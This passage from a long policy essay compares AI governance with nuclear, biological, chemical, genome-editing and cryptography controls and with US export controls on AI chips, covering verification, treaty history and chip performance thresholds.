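| Number of actors | Nine armed states; about thirty countries with power reactors | A handful of leading companies, mostly in two countries; many more able to run models | AI for training, nuclear for use |
| Demonstrated harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Break-ins by AI agents with limited damage; catastrophe is still a forecast | Nuclear |
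| Speed | Nearly 25 years from the first attack to the treaty | A new model in Anthropic's Mythos line about every ten weeks in 2026 | Nuclear |

The supply bottleneck matters more than most of the other rows, so counting the rows that favour nuclear control isn't enough to compare the two. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than uranium's. Chips also go out of date within several years, so a state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep acquiring them. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an old stockpile is nearly as dangerous as a new one.

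Trained AI models can be copied, which is a major obstacle to control that nuclear material doesn't present. In highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235 is enough for roughly one bomb, and a state needs the same amount again for the next. An AI developer can make any number of copies of a model after one training run, and spies who steal the weights don't need to train the model at all. Controls on chips are therefore much better at limiting how many organisations can train the most capable models than at limiting who can use them.

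The danger per chip also keeps changing. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for uranium since its first safeguards glossary in 1980. If an AI agency set its significant quantity at 29,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, it would have to cut that number to about 800 within two years if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year. Each revision would probably be at least as political as the argument over 8 kg of plutonium.

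Inspectors would also have little time to detect a violation. On the draft treaty's assumptions, 100,000 H100s could finish such a training run in under 12 days, close to the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for turning plutonium metal into bomb parts. Monthly visits would come too late, so inspectors would need to monitor the largest data centres continuously.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much a country gains from having more of the technology. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, extra bombs add relatively little to its security. That made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits on their arsenals. AI has no obvious point at which a government would decide it had enough.

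### What Baker learned from nuclear inspections

Baker, who wrote the 2023 study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, expresses "qualified optimism" about agreements on large-scale training. The strongest widely used systems for verifying non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans had no known major failures, although their weaker predecessors did. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems for AI inspections would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed.

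States have accepted nuclear verification while still protecting sensitive information. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their long-range missiles. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. States have also let IAEA inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuges. An IAEA history published in 1998 reported no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. Baker hopes chips could offer similar protection for AI by letting inspectors confirm facts about a training run without reading the code or weights.

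Baker's optimism therefore depends on tamper-resistant chips, which still needed substantial research in 2025. Covering a warhead is also easier, because the cover only has to hide a shape during a visit, whereas verification software would have to hide a model from a state that might spend years looking for a flaw.

Baker's other recommendation, which looks easier to follow, is to start with an incomplete system for AI, as long as its rules let officials strengthen it quickly. The reasoning is that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began by checking research reactors, then gradually extended its checks to all declared nuclear facilities and later to undeclared ones. The superpowers began with satellite monitoring because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors in 1972. They accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range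 missiles in 1991.

In the 1990s the IAEA could adopt some new inspection techniques by a majority vote, but changes that needed ratification by each country took years longer. An AI agreement could let a technical body update compute thresholds and inspection methods without a new treaty. Governments might resist this, since a future majority could use the same power to weaken the checks.

### An "IAEA for AI"

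In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in "Governance of superintelligence" that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, which would inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea the following month. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown.

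In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) make the general case that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. A week later, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls by several world leaders at the UN for pacing and coordination, but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions.

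The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are keeping promises they have already made, but it cannot license a reactor or order one to close. An AI agency with the same powers would have less authority over an American developer than the FRONTIER Act would give the US commerce secretary. Governments would first have to agree on a limit, and the agency could then help check whether they were keeping to it.

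An exact copy of the nuclear system would also do little to restrict AI development in the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI. The NPT leaves both free to develop nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only selected civilian facilities there. An AI agency would need powers inside both countries that the IAEA has never had, so it would also have to borrow from the American–Soviet missile treaties. Those treaties allowed each side between 10 and 28 inspections a year of sites that the other had declared. Each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret sites.

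Other critics reject the analogy itself. In "The nuclear governance model won't work for AI" (2023), Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argue that inspectors can measure and trace nuclear material because of its physical properties, while AI has no equivalent substance. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" opposes non-proliferation as a general approach to AI, partly because many people know how to build it and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. They argue that an agency that tried to keep AI scarce would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

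Supporters of compute controls answer the first objection by saying that inspectors can count chips, mark them and trace them from the factory. Baker finds it feasible to adapt nuclear accounting to chips, with at least three layers of defence against cheating. Baker roughly estimates that the inspections would cost about as much as those for nuclear non-proliferation, or less, if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres and developers could not evade them by using ordinary commercial chips.

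The chip analogy is close enough to support a limit on the largest training runs, at least while those runs need thousands of specialised chips. It is much weaker for finished models, small clusters and research on algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent system of scarcity than against a temporary one. An agency could give governments several years to do safety research and strengthen their defences, even if it could not keep dangerous AI scarce for decades.

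Sovereignty would remain an obstacle. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up authority even when it would serve humanity, and recommends designing agreements that make doing so politically easier. The campaign group considers the loss of power largely symbolic. That seems too optimistic for AI, where an inspector might be able to halt a company worth close to $1 trillion or a project a government considers vital to its defence.

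A modest agency could begin without that power. It might keep a register of the largest data centres, test inspection methods at a few whose operators volunteered, and hold incident reports in confidence. The United States and China could join on equal terms before either accepted a limit. The IAEA followed a similar path, but it took forty years from its founding to adopt the Additional Protocol, and did so only after Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon.

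## Biological, chemical and research controls compared

Nuclear controls depend on a scarce material that nobody can copy. Some other dangerous technologies are closer to AI in this respect. A laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a small sample, ordinary factories handle ingredients for nerve gas, and an encryption method can fit on a page. Governments and scientists have tried to restrict all of these, with mixed results.

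### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer states to build, so the United States had more to gain from a ban than from its own stockpile.

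The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but may keep any pathogen in amounts they can justify for medicine, defence or other peaceful purposes. A fermenter can grow anthrax for a vaccine or for a bomb, so compliance depends largely on the owner's intent.

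No international body checks whether members comply. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block any action. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the rest of the system consists mainly of annual reports by each state on its own laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. A support office with three full-time staff helps manage the reports.

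The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

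In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Alibek later wrote that Soviet scientists had assumed the Americans were also cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. Without inspections, neither government had a good way to reassure the other.

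Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to it. By 2001 negotiators had a draft protocol that would have made states declare their biodefence sites and highest-security laboratories, accept random visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. That July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it, arguing that a cheater could still hide work at sites it did not have to declare. The United States also feared that inspectors would learn biodefence secrets and companies' proprietary information, and American drug makers shared the concern about proprietary information.

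The draft was therefore too weak to catch a determined cheater but still too intrusive for the United States, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Negotiations on it never resumed. On 7 December 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the convention's members that it still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

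A treaty that banned superintelligence but left each state to report on itself would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments would probably be more tempted to cheat, since they expect much more from AI than Nixon expected from biological weapons.

### Chemical weapons and the industry that helped

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members, began under better conditions. Gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and in 1988 Iraq used it to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja. Gas also had limited value against armies with masks and protective suits, which could survive most attacks. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their ageing stocks.

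The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and which sites inspectors visit.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful uses | Main limit or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none beyond research, medicine and protection | A state may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals |
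| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare production above 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |

AI regulators could copy the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines schedules of listed chemicals with a ban on making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon. A compute threshold works like a schedule, because regulators can use it to identify the activities that deserve attention. But a chemist who invents a nerve agent outside the schedules still breaks the convention by making it for use as a weapon, whereas a developer whose efficient model stays below a compute threshold may break no rule.

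The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out inspections. Chemical companies helped design the inspections, and some allowed trial runs at their own plants. They wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid a reputation as suppliers of Iraq's weapons. The final rules allow a plant to cover sensitive equipment during inspections. Before the pandemic, the OPCW made roughly 240 industrial inspections a year, choosing from about 5,000 sites.

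American companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention, because it required members to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. Their trade association warned the Senate that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

Supporting limits on AI would cost AI companies more than supporting a chemical weapons ban cost chemical companies. A pesticide maker could accept a ban on nerve gas without losing sales because it did not sell nerve gas, but a limit on frontier models would restrict the main product of OpenAI or Anthropic.

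Any member can also demand a challenge inspection at a site in another member state. The accused government gets as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, as Wasil and colleagues explain. This rule is much stronger than the one in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would let either the United States or China veto a surprise inspection.

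The power to request a challenge inspection has had little direct effect. No member used it in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an unsuccessful search would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation. American law also lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds, regardless of the convention's terms.

The convention's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of all of it. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

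States can still hide chemical weapons by not declaring them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using sarin, as well as chlorine, which isn't on the convention's schedules because it is so common in industry. Russia used its veto to protect Syria at the Security Council. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but this did little to hold anyone responsible. Bashar al-Assad's government fell to a rebellion in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back.

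Russia declared the destruction of its own chemical weapons complete in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers used the Russian nerve agent Novichok against a former spy in England. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The convention has made large arsenals rare and hard to hide, but the few grams needed for an assassination are easier to hide.

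### When scientists paused their own work

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might spread cancer, although nobody had been harmed or knew whether the danger was real.

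About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They ended the pause after seven months and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. The riskiest experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

No inspector enforced the pause, but there is no well-known case of anyone breaking it. The field was small, its members knew one another, and most of them depended on public grants. They gave up only a few experiments for a few months. Over the following years, the feared accidents did not happen and NIH relaxed the rules. Frazier could fairly cite this as a case of exaggerated early fears, though the mistake did little harm because the rules were easy to loosen.

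The voluntary pause worked among people who wanted one another's approval, but it did not extend to the Soviet military, which was secretly starting to use the same techniques on pathogens.

A later dispute concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters thought such work could show which natural strains to fear. Critics thought a laboratory leak could start a pandemic. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year.

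In October 2014, after accidents at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause at first affected 21 projects, but NIH soon exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing risky proposals individually. The department reviewed only a handful of projects under the new system, partly because the system's definition of a dangerous experiment was narrow.

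The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. A year later, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for the replacement. More than a decade after the first funding pause, the government was still trying to define which research it wanted to stop. Rules on AI capabilities research would have the same difficulty, because in both fields the same experiment can serve defence and increase the danger.

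A funding pause can work well in virology, where governments provide much of the money, but it would have little effect on frontier AI, where much of the money comes from private investors.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. In 2015 an international summit called it irresponsible to use the technique in a pregnancy until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence sets very similar conditions.

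In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, supposedly to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In "Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing" (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

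The norm has held fairly well without a binding global treaty. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos instead of editing them, so few people have a strong reason to break the norm. But commercial pressure is growing. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an American start-up, Preventive, was researching embryo editing with money from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. The company said it would not go ahead unless it could show that editing was safe.

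### Secret codes from the 1970s to 2000

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, is the closest of these cases to research on AI algorithms. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate in secret without first agreeing on a key. They had no access to secret material when they developed it, but the National Security Agency (NSA) considered the technique classified.

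The following July, an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, warned a professional society that its publications on encryption might break arms export rules. Hellman and two of his students were due to present new work at a conference that October. On a university lawyer's advice, he read the students' papers aloud while they stood silently beside him, according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

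Inman sought a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, to restrict cryptography research. An internal NSA history called his bill "dead on arrival", according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). The Encryption Compendium explains that the agency settled for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publication. Sean's *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (2015) reports that Inman later thought he should have worried less about losing intelligence and taken more interest in how soon the new methods could protect people.

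The government still controlled exports. It treated strong encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s it generally let companies sell mass-market software abroad only with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that could try about 90 billion keys a second. The time that such a machine would need to try every key is:

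| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

A fixed key length therefore became outdated, just as a fixed compute threshold does. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials also applied the rules on technical data to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might attend. The Commerce Department used similar reasoning in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals in the United States from using Fable.

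The export limits on encryption collapsed because buyers could get it from other countries. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies were losing sales, online shops needed strong encryption, and courts had begun to treat code as speech. In January 2000 the Clinton administration removed most of the restrictions. Some servers kept accepting the weak export keys for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them to read traffic that users thought was secure.

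*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites the export controls on cryptography as an example of poor regulation that AI policy should avoid. The controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary products, but much of the harm fell on people whose weak keys left their communications exposed.

### The NSA and code-breaking in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

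By December the findings were more serious and the companies were much more secretive. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics. *The New York Times* then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, added that Google had done the same in November and that Anthropic's work had been paused since October.

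The same sources said the NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies might have to show the NSA any important code-breaking result first, and commercial users might lose the ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

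OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

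It remains unclear how far the work stopped. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was uncertain whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared this to a "secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models, so the claim is hard to assess. If the claim is true, the American government has been restricting AI more than its public orders suggest.

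The case for delay is better than it was in 1977. Diffie and Hellman had invented a way to protect messages, and suppressing it would have left people less safe, whereas a method of breaking codes mostly helps attackers until users have switched to stronger cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, so even a delay of several months could be useful.

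The main objection is that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, which is the same objection that defeated the export limits. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made this argument to Reuters, saying that nobody could keep "a monopoly over math". Two American companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a capable Chinese laboratory might find them too. One of Reuters' sources said that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Altman nonetheless said on a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions, because its interest in encryption was so strong.

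### Conditions that went with restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have often delayed or abandoned promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, though many still need proper study.

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which somebody gave up substantial value because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is one of the largest cases. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value that countries are forgoing at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. If that is even roughly right, a technology can be stopped even when the economic reward for pursuing it is large.

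Five conditions recur in the cases above. The ratings for AI in the table are judgements.

| Condition | A case where it helped | A case where it was missing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Recombinant DNA, a small field dependent on public grants | Encryption, with hundreds of foreign products | Met for the largest training runs; not for running models or research on algorithms |
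| Substitutes | Genome editing, because parents can test embryos | Encryption, because weak keys could not do the same job | Partly met |
| Industry support | Chemical weapons | The 2001 protocol on biological weapons | Divided |
| Visible harm | Chemical weapons | Recombinant DNA, where scientists paused anyway | Weakly met |
| Low military value | Biological weapons, in Nixon's view | Encryption | Not met |

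AI's main advantage for control is that few actors can build the most advanced systems, though more efficient algorithms may allow more to do so. Many uses of these systems have substitutes. A hospital can get much of what it wants from a specialised diagnostic tool or an older model, but no substitute offers investors or militaries the prospect of superintelligence.

The AI industry is split over strict rules, and the break-ins of 2026 did little damage compared with the chemical attack on Halabja. The pause in recombinant DNA research shows that people can act before any harm is visible, but Berg and his colleagues were asking only to delay a few experiments by a few months.

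Military value is the greatest obstacle to a mutual ban, because each state has to give up something it wants. But it can also lead a government to restrict a capability it wants to keep from spreading. The NSA reportedly asked for a pause in code-breaking research because the results were so valuable to spies, and the pause didn't require China to stop anything. The request also covered only three companies and one line of work, and users could switch to post-quantum cryptography. Limits on particular dangerous capabilities therefore look much easier to obtain than a general limit on frontier AI.

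People have also resisted some technologies that they should have used. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines sooner. Countries that built fewer nuclear power stations often burned more coal, which kills many people through air pollution.

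These cases are also a poor basis for prediction. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and this comparison covers only about half a dozen technologies, too few to show which condition mattered most. Several of the conditions also tend to occur together, since an industry is more likely to support a ban on something that has little value.

Researchers usually find these cases by looking for restraint, which creates a selection bias. If 80 per cent of the technologies on a list like Maas's had few developers, that would mean little if the same were true of 80 per cent of unrestrained technologies at the same stage. Some technologies that appear to have been restrained may simply have been too expensive or not worked well enough.

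Secret violations can also distort the record. A researcher listing successful controls in 1985 might have included the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Soviet organization Biopreparat was still making anthrax.

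## Export controls on AI chips

American export controls on AI chips are the only case in which a major government has applied non-proliferation logic to AI and enforced it. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips needed for frontier models, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to keep centrifuge parts from states that might build a bomb. The controls are meant to limit which countries can build dangerous models, but they don't forbid anyone to build one.

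### Why a few suppliers matter so much

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of lithography equipment that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC can print fairly small features with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps take time and spoil more chips.

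The United States makes few of these chips itself, so its power over them depends on an unusual legal claim, the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law can cover a chip made abroad if the factory used American technology, as every advanced factory does. In 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips that any firm made for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

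### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western governments ran such controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris around 1950 without a treaty and eventually had 17 members. They kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item usually needed the consent of all the others. Some companies still broke the rules. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the tools' controllers.

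CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides which exports to license, and no member can veto another's sale. All members must agree to add an item to the lists.

Under the unanimity rule, one member's objection could therefore stop a sale in CoCom, whereas in Wassenaar it can stop a control. Unanimous agreement is slow even among friendly members. If each of 42 governments independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only 43 per cent of the time. Russia, a Wassenaar member, was not on friendly terms with many of the others after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 the United States and several partners began adopting matching controls outside the arrangement.

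Computing also advances too quickly for annual meetings to keep export limits current. The US government's own limit on computers for civilian buyers in China rose from 7 billion theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002, because ordinary machines kept exceeding it.

The United States imposed export controls in October 2022 and asked its allies to follow. Japan tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September. Chinese factories used the delay to stock up on equipment, and in the third quarter of 2023 China accounted for 46 per cent of the Dutch equipment maker ASML's machine sales by value.

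### The chips Nvidia built to fit the rules

*Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the first aim of the October 2022 rules was to "strangle the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries". It argues that controls aimed only at the Chinese military can't work, because Beijing's policy of military–civil fusion gives the armed forces access to the best commercial AI.

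The rules needed a measurable definition of an advanced chip. The score that officials now use is called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition mattered because training spreads a model over thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

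Nvidia responded to the export controls with the A800 and H800, which could calculate as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its engineers had to work around the slower links, but the restriction did not prevent them from competing in AI development.

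The October 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test and covered any data-centre chip that scored at least 4,800. It also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. Weaker chips could also need clearance if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored about 2,370 with a density of 2.9, just outside both tests.

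| Chip | Score | Density | Link speed, GB/s | Memory speed, TB/s | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | Restricted October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.4 | Restricted October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.4 | Restricted October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Licence required April 2025; sales approved that August |
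| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Effectively barred until January 2026, then case by case |

The H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory speed. Its memory was faster than the H100's. Reasoning models generate long chains of text before they answer, so their growth made this gap in the rules more important than it had looked in 2023.

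In December 2024 US officials restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a licence. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the package rewarded countries such as Japan and the Netherlands for adopting matching rules. The Entity List can leave out important companies. The Congressional Research Service found that Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was still not on it in September 2025.

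### The diffusion rule and the price of a licence

Chinese companies could also use American chips in other countries. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could trade chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other embargoed states would normally get none. Most other countries faced a limit, generally equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each over three years, unless the chips went to approved data centres.

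The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This was the closest American export law had come to controlling a frontier model itself. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

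Policy on direct sales to China was also changing. In April 2025 officials required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 there. In August they approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose performance score is nearly seven times the H20's, if the government received 25 per cent.

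In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chips from Taiwan must first go to an American laboratory for testing, and the government collects a 25 per cent import tariff on them.

This arrangement may be illegal. American export law bars the government from charging fees in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) does not settle whether the arrangement breaks either rule, but notes that the chip companies have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licences if they won.

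The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that officials would struggle to enforce the conditions once the chips were in China, and that Beijing could still choose which imports to allow. The second warning proved especially accurate. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Even then, each company had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case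 import licenses* (2026).

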